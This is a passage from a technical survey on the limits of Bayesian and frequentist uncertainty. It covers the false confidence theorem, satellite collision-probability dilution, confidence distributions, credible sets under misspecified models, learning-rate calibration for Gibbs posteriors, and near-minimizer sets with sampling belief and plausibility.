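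A stronger reason to think the theorem matters is that the same thing happens with hypotheses nobody designed to cause trouble. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) gives an example using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ. The data are ten normal observations with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, so the true ratio is 10, and the false hypothesis is that it is 9 or less. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the posterior probability of this hypothesis was usually close to 1, even though Martin used a prior that other statisticians had designed for this ratio.

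The reason is again that the ratio exceeds 9 only in a narrow region, where μ lies between 0 and σ/9. That region is about a third as wide as the standard error of the mean, so it can hold at most about 15% of the posterior. "The ratio is 9 or less" is therefore the complement of a small set in terms of μ and σ, although this isn't obvious from the ratio alone.

Carmichael and Williams find similar behaviour in products and ratios. In one example, they draw one observation from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10 and one from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The product of the two upper limits is 10, but with standard default priors, the interval from 4 to 16 almost never gets more than half of the posterior probability. In another example, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 have means of 0.1 and 0.01, so the ratio of the means is 10. Even with 100 observations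 from each, the interval from 6 to 14 gets a posterior probability of 0.05 or less in more than 80% of samples.

In these ratio problems the data contain very little information about the quantity of interest. A confidence procedure with guaranteed coverage must sometimes return an infinitely long interval, which in effect means "don't know". A posterior cannot express this, because lowering the probability of one region raises the probability of the rest. Martin (2019) accepts that one might dismiss such "impossible" problems as impractical, but regards them as good tests of a theory's foundations.

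Another of Martin's examples is less convincing. It uses 25 points scattered around a straight line with intercept 0.3, slope 0.1 and noise variance 1. The line crosses zero at −3, and the false hypothesis is that the crossing is above −1. Martin reports a very high rate of false confidence at every threshold across 1,000 simulated data sets, which is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Under a rough normal approximation, the posterior often favours the false hypothesis but rarely strongly, giving it a probability above 0.5 in about 70% of data sets and above 0.95 in only about 2%.

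### Satellites that look safer when the tracking is worse

The theorem grew out of a problem in satellite operations. Operators track satellites with some error and have to decide whether to move one out of the way of another. The standard analysis projects the two objects onto a plane at their closest approach. The unknown parameter is the displacement between them, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and they collide if its length is at most R, their combined radius. In a simplified version, the tracking data give an estimate y of θ, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in the two directions. With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal and centred on y, and the collision probability is the posterior probability that θ lies in the disc of radius R around zero.

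The following figures are for R = 2. The first two columns of results give the collision probability when the estimated distance is 0 (a direct hit) and when it is 5. The last column gives the plausibility of a collision when the estimated distance is 5, using the calibrated contour for θ.

| Tracking error σ | Collision probability, estimate 0 | Collision probability, estimate 5 | Plausibility of collision, estimate 5 |
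|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.033 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.956 |

With an error of 10, the collision probability can't exceed 0.02, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. Analysts call this probability dilution. As tracking gets worse, the posterior spreads over a larger area while the disc stays the same size. An operator who manoeuvres only when the probability exceeds 0.05 would never manoeuvre at this error. The plausibility of a collision instead rises towards 1, because worse data make a collision harder to rule out.

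Operators could manoeuvre whenever the contour gives a collision a plausibility of at least 0.05. Validity then ensures that they miss at most 5% of the cases in which the satellites are on a collision course. But with an error of 10, they would have to manoeuvre whenever the estimated distance is below about 26, and nearly all of those manoeuvres would be unnecessary if collisions are rare.

Practitioners already know about dilution. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, written for NASA's collision-risk programme, Hejduk, Snow and Newman call the false sense of safety a known deficiency of the collision probability. *Space Oddity?* treats the problem as inference about the miss distance. It finds that the usual estimate of the collision probability can be badly biased, but that highly accurate inference about the distance is possible.

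### Confidence distributions as a remedy

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, argue that the remedy is to build a distribution directly for the distance, without going through a posterior for θ. Write δ for the true distance. Their confidence distribution gives "the distance is δ or less" the probability

C(δ) = the chance of an estimated distance larger than the observed one, if the true distance is δ.

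At the true value of δ, C(δ) is uniform between 0 and 1 over repeated samples, which is the defining property of a confidence distribution. With an estimated distance of 5, an error of 2.5 and R = 2, the confidence in a collision is 0.222, while the posterior probability is about 0.05.

The posterior is misleading because the noise inflates the squared distance twice. Errors in two directions make the squared estimated distance too large by 2σ² on average. The posterior then spreads θ around the estimate, which adds another 2σ² to the expected squared distance, when a correction would subtract 2σ². Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 estimates at each of several noise levels with a true distance of 1.99, at which the satellites just barely collide. As the noise increased, the posterior probability of a miss rose. The confidence distribution assigned a miss more than 0.95 confidence in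 only about 5% of the simulations at every noise level.

The abstract of *Confidence in confidence distributions!* calls the confidence distribution method free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, point out that it can't be, because the false confidence theorem covers every probability distribution with a bounded density. In their counterexample, the true distance is 2, and the false hypothesis is that the distance is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. The confidence in this hypothesis tends to be high. For example, it is about 0.96 when the error is 4 and the estimated distance is 5.7.

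Their fix keeps the confidence distribution but uses 1 − |2C(δ) − 1| as a contour, which is highest at the median and falls away on both sides. The belief in the same false hypothesis then drops to about 0.14. They conclude that coverage alone isn't enough to prevent false confidence. The confidence sets also have to be nested, and one has to use them as a contour instead of adding up probabilities.

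Each side is right about the question it addresses. Satellite operators want to know whether the distance is below R, and Martin and colleagues agree that a confidence distribution for the distance is reliable for that purpose. But people usually want to use a distribution to answer every other question by ordinary probability calculations, and a confidence distribution doesn't allow that. A new quantity generally needs a new confidence distribution, and there is no general method for deriving it from the old one.

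### Error rates averaged over a prior

The main Bayesian reply is that the error rate that matters is the one averaged over the prior. Suppose θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from the model. Among the cases where a hypothesis A has posterior probability at least 1 − α, A is false in at most a fraction α. This follows from the definition of posterior probability and holds for every hypothesis, including "θ is outside 1.0 to 1.1". If θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, it falls between 1.0 and 1.1 only about 0.4% of the time, so someone who always declares it to be outside is right about 99.6% of the time.

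Validity concerns how often the posterior probability of A is high when A is false, whereas the Bayesian guarantee concerns how often A is false when that probability is high. Both statements about the interval can therefore be correct: "outside" has a posterior probability of at least 0.96 every time it is false, and "outside" is almost always true. Martin (2019) accepts that false confidence is not a concern when the prior is genuine, but adds that the Bayesian guarantee is only as meaningful as the prior.

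In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) study what happens when the parameters don't come from the prior. They stack a posterior's credible regions at all levels into a contour, as one can do with confidence sets. If the prior is correct, the contour at the true parameter is α or less with probability at most α, averaged over parameters and data. This guarantee can fail if the parameters come from another distribution. For example, the earlier interval based on a normal prior with mean 50 almost never covered θ when θ was 60.

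Frequentist validity is a stronger requirement than the Bayesian guarantee. If the error rate is at most α at every fixed θ, then its average is at most α under any distribution of θ, so a valid method has the Bayesian guarantee for every prior. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that people who use priors for convenience adjust their credible regions until they have valid coverage. In their simulation of a regression with varying spread, the unadjusted regions were too small under some ways of generating the parameters, but the adjusted regions were valid under all of them. This validity still depends on the model for the data being correct.

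The LessWrong post argues that someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should assign a low probability to a collision, since very few pairs ever collide. That would justify a low number based on the actual frequency of collisions, but the flat prior gives equal weight to equal areas of an unlimited plane, so the 0.02 in the table depends only on R and σ. A Bayesian could replace the flat prior with a realistic distribution of displacements, and could also act on probabilities much smaller than 0.05, since a collision is far worse than a manoeuvre. Both steps are sensible, but they require information that the standard calculation leaves out.

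Some Bayesians already distrust flat priors for similar reasons. In a 2015 blog post, *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities is that they tend to be too strong*, Andrew Gelman refuses to offer 9 to 1 odds on a pattern that could plausibly be due to chance, though a flat prior would imply them. In the example with x = 1.5, the odds that θ is positive are 14 to 1 under the flat prior and about 6 to 1 under the normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A more realistic prior helps with many questions, but it can't remove false confidence altogether, because the theorem applies wherever the distribution came from.

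### Which hypotheses are affected

The theorem doesn't identify which hypotheses cause trouble in a given problem, and Martin (2019) considers this the real danger. An analyst with one question can check how the posterior behaves for that question, but someone who writes software for others can't know what questions its users will ask.

Martin's 2024 paper gives a partial answer for normal data in any number of dimensions, with a known covariance matrix and a flat prior. The answer also holds approximately for many other models, because their estimates are close to normal in large samples. It depends on the shape of the hypothesis.

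Posterior probabilities do not mislead for hypotheses with a straight boundary, such as the half-space "θ₁ + θ₂ is greater than 3". If the true parameter lies exactly on the boundary, the hypothesis is just barely false, and its posterior probability is uniform between 0 and 1 over repeated samples. It therefore exceeds 0.95 in 5% of them, as it should. The earlier hypothesis "θ above 0" was the one-dimensional case.

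Now let G be a convex region, such as a disc, with the true parameter on its edge, and consider the hypothesis that θ lies outside G. A straight line (or a plane, in higher dimensions) touches G at the true parameter and has all of G on one side. The half-space on the other side lies entirely outside G, and its posterior probability is uniformly distributed across samples. The hypothesis contains that half-space and more, so its posterior probability is higher in every sample. The posterior probability of this false hypothesis therefore exceeds 1 − α in more than a share α of samples. The argument uses only the touching line, so it also applies to some non-convex regions.

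In Martin's example, G is a disc of radius 1 in the plane and the errors have standard deviation 1. The posterior probability that θ lies outside the disc is always above 0.6, even when the true parameter is on its edge.

The collision region is also a disc, which explains why dilution always errs in the same direction. When the true displacement is on the disc's edge, the posterior probability of a collision is too low. A high collision probability is therefore a reliable warning, but a low one doesn't establish that an approach is safe. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced analysts use the probability to identify dangerous approaches but not to certify safe ones.

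Martin doesn't think convexity is the fundamental cause, and expects similar results when the true parameter is near the edge instead of exactly on it. The 2024 paper conjectures that every hypothesis about a non-linear function of the parameters has at least mild false confidence, because such functions can systematically shift probability in one direction. Carmichael and Williams also found the most extreme cases among non-linear functions of several parameters. No one has proved the conjecture or found a general way to tell how badly a given hypothesis is affected.

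## Credible sets when none of the candidate models is true

The guarantees given so far for credible sets and plausibility contours assume that one of the candidate models generated the data. If none did, the posterior usually still concentrates around the best parameter under log loss as data accumulate, but it is often too wide or too narrow.

### The candidate closest to the data source

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate density f(z; θ) is from the density g(z) that actually generated the data:

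KL(θ) = E[log g(Z) − log f(Z; θ)].

The divergence is zero if the two densities match and positive otherwise. Its first term doesn't depend on θ, and its second is the log loss. The divergence therefore equals the risk under log loss minus a constant, so the closest candidate's parameter, θ₀, minimizes that risk.

Posteriors move towards θ₀ because the likelihood of θ is e^(−nR̂(θ)), where R̂ is the empirical risk under log loss. If a candidate's empirical risk is 0.1 higher than that of θ₀, its likelihood after 100 observations is e⁻¹⁰ (about 1/22,000) times that of θ₀. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove that, under regularity conditions, the posterior shrinks to θ₀ and approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂.

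Whether θ₀ is worth knowing depends on the model. For normal candidates with a fixed variance, log loss is proportional to squared error, apart from an additive constant, so θ₀ is the population mean. But log loss grows without limit as a candidate's density at an observation approaches zero. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) states that this makes θ₀ sensitive to outliers. If 99% of a population lies near 0 and 1% near 100, the closest normal candidate with variance 1 has a mean of about 1, where there are almost no data.

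The regularity conditions can also fail in ordinary-looking problems. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) toss a fair coin for each data point. After heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around 0. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials of different degrees, each with the same noise variance at every x, and the best of them is the flat line y = 0. As the sample grew, most of the posterior probability went to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted badly.

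This can happen because a Bayesian prediction averages over many candidates, and the average need not be a candidate itself. If the candidate curves all pass near (0, 0) but differ elsewhere, their average prediction is narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere, like the real noise. Under log loss, this average can predict better than any single candidate, including θ₀, so the posterior need not concentrate on θ₀.

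### A credible interval with the right centre and the wrong width

Suppose an analyst models 100 observations as normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but their variance is really 4. The observations average 5. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, so the 95% credible interval runs from 4.804 to 5.196.

In repeated samples, the average actually varies around the population mean with standard deviation 2/√100 = 0.2. The interval extends 0.196 either side of the average, which is only 0.98 standard deviations, so it contains the population mean in about 67% of samples. Collecting more data doesn't raise this percentage, because the width of the interval and the error of the average shrink at the same rate.

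This is Kleijn and van der Vaart's example with a variance of 4 filled in. The coverage would be about 16% with a true variance of 100 and over 99.9% with a true variance of 1/4.

In general, the width depends on two properties of the loss at θ₀. Let V be the second derivative of the risk, which measures how sharply the risk rises on either side of θ₀. Let Λ be the variance of the slope of the loss from one observation to the next. In large samples,

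variance of the posterior ≈ 1/(nV),

variance of θ̂ over repeated samples ≈ Λ/(nV²).

Under log loss, Λ equals V if the model is correct, so the two variances agree. In the example, V is 1 and Λ is 4. With several parameters, V and Λ are matrices, and the covariance of θ̂ is the sandwich covariance, V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n.

Misspecification also causes false confidence in simple one-sided hypotheses, which don't have this problem when the model is correct. If the population mean is 0, the posterior probability that θ is above 0 reaches 0.95 in 21% of samples, compared with 5% under a correct model.

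Treating the variance as unknown too is a remedy in this example, but it fails if the noise varies in a way that no candidate allows. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) simulates a regression with four coefficients in which the noise depends on the first predictor. A Bayesian model with normal noise of constant but unknown variance gave 95% regions that covered the coefficients in 81% of samples of size 100 and 77% of samples of size 1,000.

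### Plausibility contours on the same wrong model

The likelihood-based contour from the model with variance 1 is

pl(θ) = 2 · [1 − Φ(10 · |5 − θ|)].

The plausibility is 0.05 or more from 4.804 to 5.196, which is exactly the credible interval, so this region also has 67% coverage. The population mean has a plausibility of 0.05 or less in 33% of samples, but if the plausibility function were valid, this would happen in at most 5%.

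Martin calibrates the relative likelihood by comparing it with its distribution under candidate θ. When the data come from a more spread-out population, low relative likelihoods are more common than that distribution implies, so the proof of validity no longer holds.

Shafer's uncalibrated contour has the same problem. With the wrong variance, it gives the population mean a plausibility of 0.05 or less in 22% of samples, compared with 1.4% with the correct variance. The error comes from the likelihood, so it will affect any method that uses the likelihood without correcting it.

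### Gibbs posteriors and the learning rate

The usual Bayesian repair replaces the likelihood with a loss and adds a tuning constant η, the learning rate. The resulting Gibbs posterior is

π_η(θ | z) = e^(−ηnR̂(θ)) π(θ) / ∫ e^(−ηnR̂(t)) π(t) dt.

Log loss with η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At η = 0 the data have no influence, so the result is the prior.

Jewson reviews a justification for this formula that doesn't need a true model. Among all probability distributions q over Θ, the Gibbs posterior minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior plus η times the total loss on the data, averaged over q. This balances closeness to the prior against fit to the data, for any loss. But the argument doesn't determine η. Multiplying a loss by 10 leaves the best parameter unchanged but makes the Gibbs posterior much narrower, so the analyst has to set the scale in some other way.

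In the example with 100 observations, log loss is (z − θ)²/2 plus a constant. With a flat prior, the Gibbs posterior is normal with mean 5 and variance 1/(100η). A rate of η = 1/4 gives a variance of 4/100, which is the actual variance of the average. The 95% interval becomes 5 ± 0.392, and its coverage returns to 95%.

| Learning rate | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ± 0.196 | 67% |
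| 1/2 | 5 ± 0.277 | 83% |
| 1/4 | 5 ± 0.392 | 95% |
| 1/10 | 5 ± 0.620 | 99.8% |

A rate of 1/4 gives the 100 observations the weight of 25. This also increases the influence of an informative prior, which can move the centre of the interval.

Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 also repairs Shafer's contour, but it has no effect on the calibrated one because it leaves the ranking of relative likelihoods unchanged. Repairing the calibrated contour requires changing the distribution used to calibrate it, for example by bootstrapping. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) considers a different kind of contour, which comes directly from a loss and a prior. In its example, a straight line fitted to a curve, this contour has the same peak as the Gibbs posterior and also needs a calibrated learning rate.

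A Gibbs posterior can also use a loss that doesn't come from any model. With absolute loss, it describes the population median without assumptions about the population's shape. The drawback, as Syring and Martin (2015) point out in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, is that it provides inference only about the median.

### Choosing the rate from the data

The correct rate in the example was V/Λ = 1/4, but in practice Λ depends on the unknown population. Syring and Martin estimate the coverage by bootstrapping and adjust the rate until it is right:

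1. Draw many new samples, with replacement, from the observed data.
2. For a trial value of η, compute a 95% credible set from each new sample.
3. Count how many of these sets contain θ̂, the estimate from the original data, which plays the part of θ₀.
4. Lower η if the share is below 95%, raise it if the share is above 95%, and repeat.

In the normal example, the averages of the new samples vary around 5 with a variance close to s²/100, where s² is the variance of the observed data. The procedure therefore settles near η = 1/s², which is close to 1/4.

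Grünwald and van Ommen aim instead to make the posterior concentrate near θ₀ and predict well. For each value of η, their SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order. At each step, it forms the Gibbs posterior from the observations so far, computes the log loss of each candidate on the next observation, and averages these losses over the posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total of these averages. Because the algorithm averages the candidates' losses instead of scoring their averaged prediction, a mixture that predicts better than its members does not lower the total. In one illustration of the coin-toss problem with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and avoided most of the overfitting.

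In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) compare the coverage of intervals produced by four rules for choosing the learning rate. In their normal example, when the assumed variance was far too small, coverage was well below 95% for SafeBayes intervals but close to 95% for Syring and Martin's. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on a predictor, only Syring and Martin's intervals reached 95% coverage.

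In their hardest example, Wu and Martin estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice, defined as the cut-off that best predicts whether a patient reports feeling better. No rule for choosing the learning rate worked with a badly misspecified logistic model, because the model puts the cut-off in the wrong place and changing the learning rate mainly changes the width of the posterior. Larger samples made the coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A Gibbs posterior that used the prediction errors directly as its loss reached 95% coverage with Syring and Martin's rule. The loss determines which quantity the posterior estimates, and calibrating the learning rate can't correct a poor choice of loss.

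Syring and Martin's method is slow because each bootstrap sample and each trial rate needs a new posterior. Onizuka instead derives formulas for η from estimates of V and Λ. In a regression on 88 house prices, one formula took 0.2 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for bootstrap calibration. In the simulation where the noise depended on a predictor, its regions had 92% coverage with 100 observations. Regions from an older formula by Lyddon and colleagues, which also uses V and Λ, had 45% coverage.

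*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) keeps the bootstrap idea but gives the observations random weights instead of drawing new samples. The method can then reweight and reuse one set of posterior draws, and needs new draws only when the reweighting becomes unreliable.

### Why one rate may not be enough

With several parameters, the Gibbs posterior has covariance V⁻¹/(ηn) in large samples, while θ̂ has the sandwich covariance V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n. Changing η scales the posterior by the same factor in every direction, so the posterior covariance can match the sandwich covariance only if Λ is a multiple of V.

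Onizuka gives an example with two independent quantities whose variances are 1 and 5. The aim is to estimate both means, using half the squared error as the loss. The Gibbs posterior has variance 1/(ηn) for each mean, but the estimates have variances 1/n and 5/n. The first mean needs a rate of 1 and the second needs 1/5. With a flat prior and known variances, the separate 95% intervals have the following coverage:

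| How one chooses the rate | Rate | Coverage, first mean | Coverage, second mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| To suit the first mean | 1 | 95% | 62% |
| Lyddon and colleagues' formula | 0.60 | 98.9% | 74% |
| Onizuka's formula | 0.33 | 99.9% | 87% |
| 95% coverage for both means jointly | 0.29 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 95% coverage on average (Sugasawa) | 0.28 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| To suit the second mean | 0.20 | over 99.9% | 95% |

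The fourth row shows what Syring and Martin's method aims for when it calibrates a joint region, which is a disc that contains both means together in 95% of samples. The disc is too wide in the direction of the first mean, so its area is about 50% larger than that of a correctly shaped ellipse with the same coverage. Sugasawa warns that calibrating average coverage doesn't ensure 95% coverage for each parameter.

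The rate can also depend on the level, even in large samples. Syring and Martin conclude otherwise, but their conclusion holds only when one rate can match the whole covariance. In the example with two means, the 95% joint region needs a rate of 0.29, while the 50% region needs about 0.40. Onizuka's formulas give one rate, and therefore one posterior, for all levels, but the regions from that posterior can't have exact coverage at every level.

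The problem also appears with more complicated models. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports simulations of a misspecified model for linked counts. In one setting with 500 observations, calibrated 95% intervals covered two of the parameters in 94% and 95% of samples, but covered the parameter linking the counts in only 89%. A method without a learning rate covered that parameter in 93%.

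Other corrections change the shape of the posterior as well as its spread. Jewson describes one that adjusts the curvature of the log-likelihood and another that replaces the log-likelihood with an expression based on its slope and the estimated variance of that slope. In large samples, both give a posterior covariance that matches the sandwich covariance.

### Large-sample and finite-sample guarantees

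In the normal example, a rate of 1/4 gives exactly 95% coverage at every sample size if the data are normal, the prior is flat and the analyst knows that the variance is 4. An analyst who knew the variance would have used it in the model, so in practice the rate has to be estimated. If it is estimated by bootstrapping, coverage is close to 95% with 100 observations but only about 90% with ten, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the variance.

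The theory behind these repairs is mostly about large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem and the formulas based on V and Λ describe limits as the sample size grows. Syring and Martin give a large-sample argument for their method, but Wu and Martin noted in 2020 that nobody had formally proved that it provides valid uncertainty quantification. Sugasawa gives only a heuristic justification for a rate chosen from the data. Dey and Williams object that work on Gibbs posteriors either ignores coverage or fails to prove it for finite samples. In *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*, Dey, Martin and Williams (2024) prove finite-sample coverage for a related construction under a condition on the loss and the population.

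Even perfect calibration would guarantee coverage only for the chosen credible sets. The false confidence theorem still applies to any Gibbs posterior with a bounded density.

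## Belief and plausibility that the lowest-risk parameter lies in a region

Dey and Williams offer a guarantee that holds at a fixed sample size, even if no candidate is true. They start from the set of candidates that fit the sample almost as well as the best-fitting one, and define belief and plausibility from how this set varies between samples.

### Uniform convergence

For a single candidate chosen in advance, the empirical risk settles near the risk as the sample grows. This isn't enough to identify the best candidate, because the one that looks best in the sample may owe its position to luck, and a longer list of candidates gives luck more chances. One needs a limit on the error for all candidates at once:

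Pr( |R̂(θ) − R(θ)| ≤ t for every θ in Θ ) ≥ 1 − α.

A set of candidates, together with its loss, has the uniform convergence property if, for every positive t and α, this inequality holds once the sample is large enough. The required sample size depends on t and α, and an analyst needs a bound on it to use the property.

For binary classifiers, uniform convergence holds for every population if the VC dimension is finite, with a sample size that doesn't depend on the population. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane into two classes. Dey and Williams need a weaker condition, because their property only has to hold for the population that produced the data. But an analyst who knows nothing about that population usually has to use a bound that holds for every population.

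### The near-minimizer set

The near-minimizer set contains every parameter whose empirical risk is within ε of the lowest:

Θ̂_ε = { θ : R̂(θ) ≤ inf R̂ + ε }.

Suppose every empirical risk is within ε/2 of its risk. Then for any candidate θ,

R̂(θ₀) ≤ R(θ₀) + ε/2 ≤ R(θ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(θ) + ε.

The middle step holds because θ₀ has the lowest risk. The empirical risk of θ₀ is therefore at most ε above that of any other candidate, so θ₀ belongs to the near-minimizer set. If the supposition holds with probability at least 1 − α, the near-minimizer set is a confidence set of level 1 − α for the best parameter.

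Coverage alone is worth little, since the whole parameter space also covers θ₀. The set should also leave out bad candidates. Take any θ in the near-minimizer set, and suppose again that every empirical risk is within ε/2 of its risk. Then

R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(θ₀) + 3ε/2 ≤ R(θ₀) + 2ε.

Every member of the set therefore has a risk within 2ε of the lowest. Dey and Williams state that coverage and this limit on size hold together with probability at least 1 − 2α, and Dey repeats the figure in the 2025 dissertation. They add the failure probabilities of two separate theorems to get it. But both follow from the same event, so they hold together with probability at least 1 − α.

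For a worked example, take three classifiers, each tested on the same 1,000 independent cases, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of n independent losses between 0 and 1:

Pr( |R̂(θ) − R(θ)| > t ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The probability that at least one of the three errors exceeds t is at most three times this, or 6e^(−2000t²). This bound equals 0.05 when t is about 0.049, so ε is about 0.098. If the empirical risks are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, the cut-off is 0.298, which excludes only the third classifier.

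The theorem limits the excess risk of the survivors to 0.196, but the data give a tighter bound for the second classifier. Its empirical risk is 0.05 above the lowest, so on the same event its risk is at most 0.05 + 0.098 = 0.148 above the best. With 100,000 cases, ε would be about 0.0098, because Hoeffding's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As the sample grows, the near-minimizer set shrinks toward the set of parameters with the lowest risk.

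For the coin whose ten tosses gave seven 1s, Dey and Williams show how to replace Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities. At the 95% level, the smallest ε that works for every coin is 0.7, compared with 0.86 from Hoeffding. The empirical risks of the two predictions were 0.3 and 0.7, so both remain in the set. The set excludes a prediction only if at least nine of the ten tosses differ from it.

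More flexible models need much more data. Dey and Williams give a formula for a neural network with ten hidden units and limits on the size of its weights. If the inputs have length 1 and both weight limits are 1, the formula gives an ε of about 16.9/√n at the 95% level. The loss in their example lies between 0 and 1, so with fewer than about 285 cases the set contains every network. Reducing ε to 0.1 takes about 28,500 cases.

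The guarantee also assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size beforehand. Dey names this as a limitation, because scientists often look at their data to decide whether to collect more. Someone who keeps sampling until the near-minimizer set excludes a hypothesis they want to reject can no longer rely on the 95% guarantee.

Machine learning researchers study similar sets for another purpose. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call them Rashomon sets, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Each set contains all models whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They choose the reference model in advance instead of using the model that best fits the sample. They use these sets to find how much an accurate model can rely on a particular variable. They measure this reliance by how much scrambling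 the variable increases the model's loss. When they studied COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict reoffending, they concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

That question is about all good models, whereas Dey and Williams ask about the best one. The two questions are connected because any property shared by every model in a set containing θ₀ is also a property of θ₀.

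### Several best parameters, or none

The proof of coverage does not require θ₀ to be unique. If several parameters share the lowest risk, the same event puts all of them in the near-minimizer set. A 95% set therefore contains every best parameter at once in at least 95% of samples. This matters for neural networks, which usually have many best sets of weights.

If no parameter attains the lowest risk, one can instead try to cover all parameters whose risk is within δ of the infimum, for some δ smaller than ε. Suppose every empirical risk is within (ε − δ)/2 of its risk. For any such parameter θ,

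R̂(θ) ≤ inf R + δ + (ε − δ)/2 ≤ inf R̂ + δ + (ε − δ) = inf R̂ + ε,

so the near-minimizer set contains them all. Part of the tolerance ε now goes to δ, which leaves less for sampling error.

In the example where the candidates are rational numbers and every observation equals π, there is no sampling error. The near-minimizer set consists of the rational numbers within ε of π, and it is empty only when ε = 0.

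*Inference for Fréchet Mean Sets* (2026) uses near-minimizers for a related problem. A Fréchet mean is a point that minimizes the average squared distance to the data, and a curved or branching space can have more than one. The paper's empirical set contains every point whose empirical risk is at most the lowest empirical risk multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. As the sample grows, the probability that this set contains all the true minimizers tends to 1, and this result requires no upper bound on the lowest risk. The paper then uses the set to choose which comparisons to calibrate.

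### Sampling belief and sampling plausibility

A new sample would give a different near-minimizer set. Over repeated samples it is therefore a random set, with its own belief and plausibility functions:

bel_ε(A) = Pr( Θ̂_ε lies wholly inside A ),

pl_ε(A) = Pr( Θ̂_ε meets A ).

These are the sampling belief and sampling plausibility of A. For a given A, they depend only on the population, the sample size and ε, not on the observed data.

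For the coin, we can calculate belief and plausibility exactly. With ten tosses and ε = 0.7, the near-minimizer set excludes candidate 1 when at most one toss is a 1, and excludes candidate 0 when at least nine tosses are 1s.

| Probability of a 1 | Best candidate | Plausibility of 0 | Plausibility of 1 | Belief in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
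| 0.3 | 0 | over 0.999 | 0.851 | 0.149 |
| 0.1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 0.264 | 0.736 |

Dey and Williams prove that a region with low plausibility can't contain the best parameter. Suppose the near-minimizer set covers θ₀ with probability at least 1 − α. If θ₀ lies in A, then the set meets A whenever it contains θ₀. Hence

pl_ε(A) ≥ Pr( θ₀ is in Θ̂_ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

So if pl_ε(A) is below 1 − α, θ₀ is not in A. In the last two rows of the table, with α = 0.05, candidate 1 has a plausibility below 0.95 and is not the best candidate.

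Duality gives a matching result for belief. If bel_ε(A) is above α, the plausibility of the region outside A is below 1 − α, so θ₀ must be in A. This also follows directly, because if θ₀ were outside A, the near-minimizer set could lie inside A only by missing θ₀, which happens with probability at most α.

If several parameters are best, the proof works for each separately. A plausibility below 1 − α therefore means that A contains none of them, and a belief above α means that A contains all of them. For the fair coin in the first row, both candidates tie for best, and neither has a plausibility below 0.95.

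Even if no parameter is best, low plausibility shows that the risks in A stay some distance above the infimum, provided that ε exceeds twice the sampling error by some margin. If they did not, A would contain parameters with risks arbitrarily close to the infimum, and at least one of them would be in the near-minimizer set with probability at least 1 − α.

### Reading the numbers

Sampling belief and plausibility describe how often a procedure would return certain sets, so they are not degrees of belief in the ordinary sense. They are interpreted by which side of a threshold they fall on. With α = 0.05, a belief of 0.149 proves that candidate 0 is best, and a belief of 0.736 would be no better a proof. A plausibility of 0.851 proves that candidate 1 is not best. On the usual scale, a belief of 0.149 would be weak support, and a plausibility of 0.851 would leave a hypothesis quite plausible.

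The theorem can hold with certainty because these numbers, like the location of θ₀, are facts about the population. Under Martin's definition of validity, plausibility depends on the data, and a true hypothesis may get a low value in a small share of samples. A sampling plausibility doesn't vary from sample to sample, so Dey and Williams can require it to be high for every true hypothesis.

However, a region can have high plausibility without containing the lowest-risk parameter. When the coin lands 1 with probability 0.45, candidate 1 has a plausibility of 0.977 although candidate 0 is best. Ten tosses are too few to separate two predictions with risks of 0.45 and 0.55, so the near-minimizer set nearly always contains both. With 1,000 tosses, the necessary ε falls to about 0.06, and the plausibility of candidate 1 drops to about 0.12. Making ε larger than necessary raises the plausibility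 of every region, and a large enough ε makes them all equal to 1.

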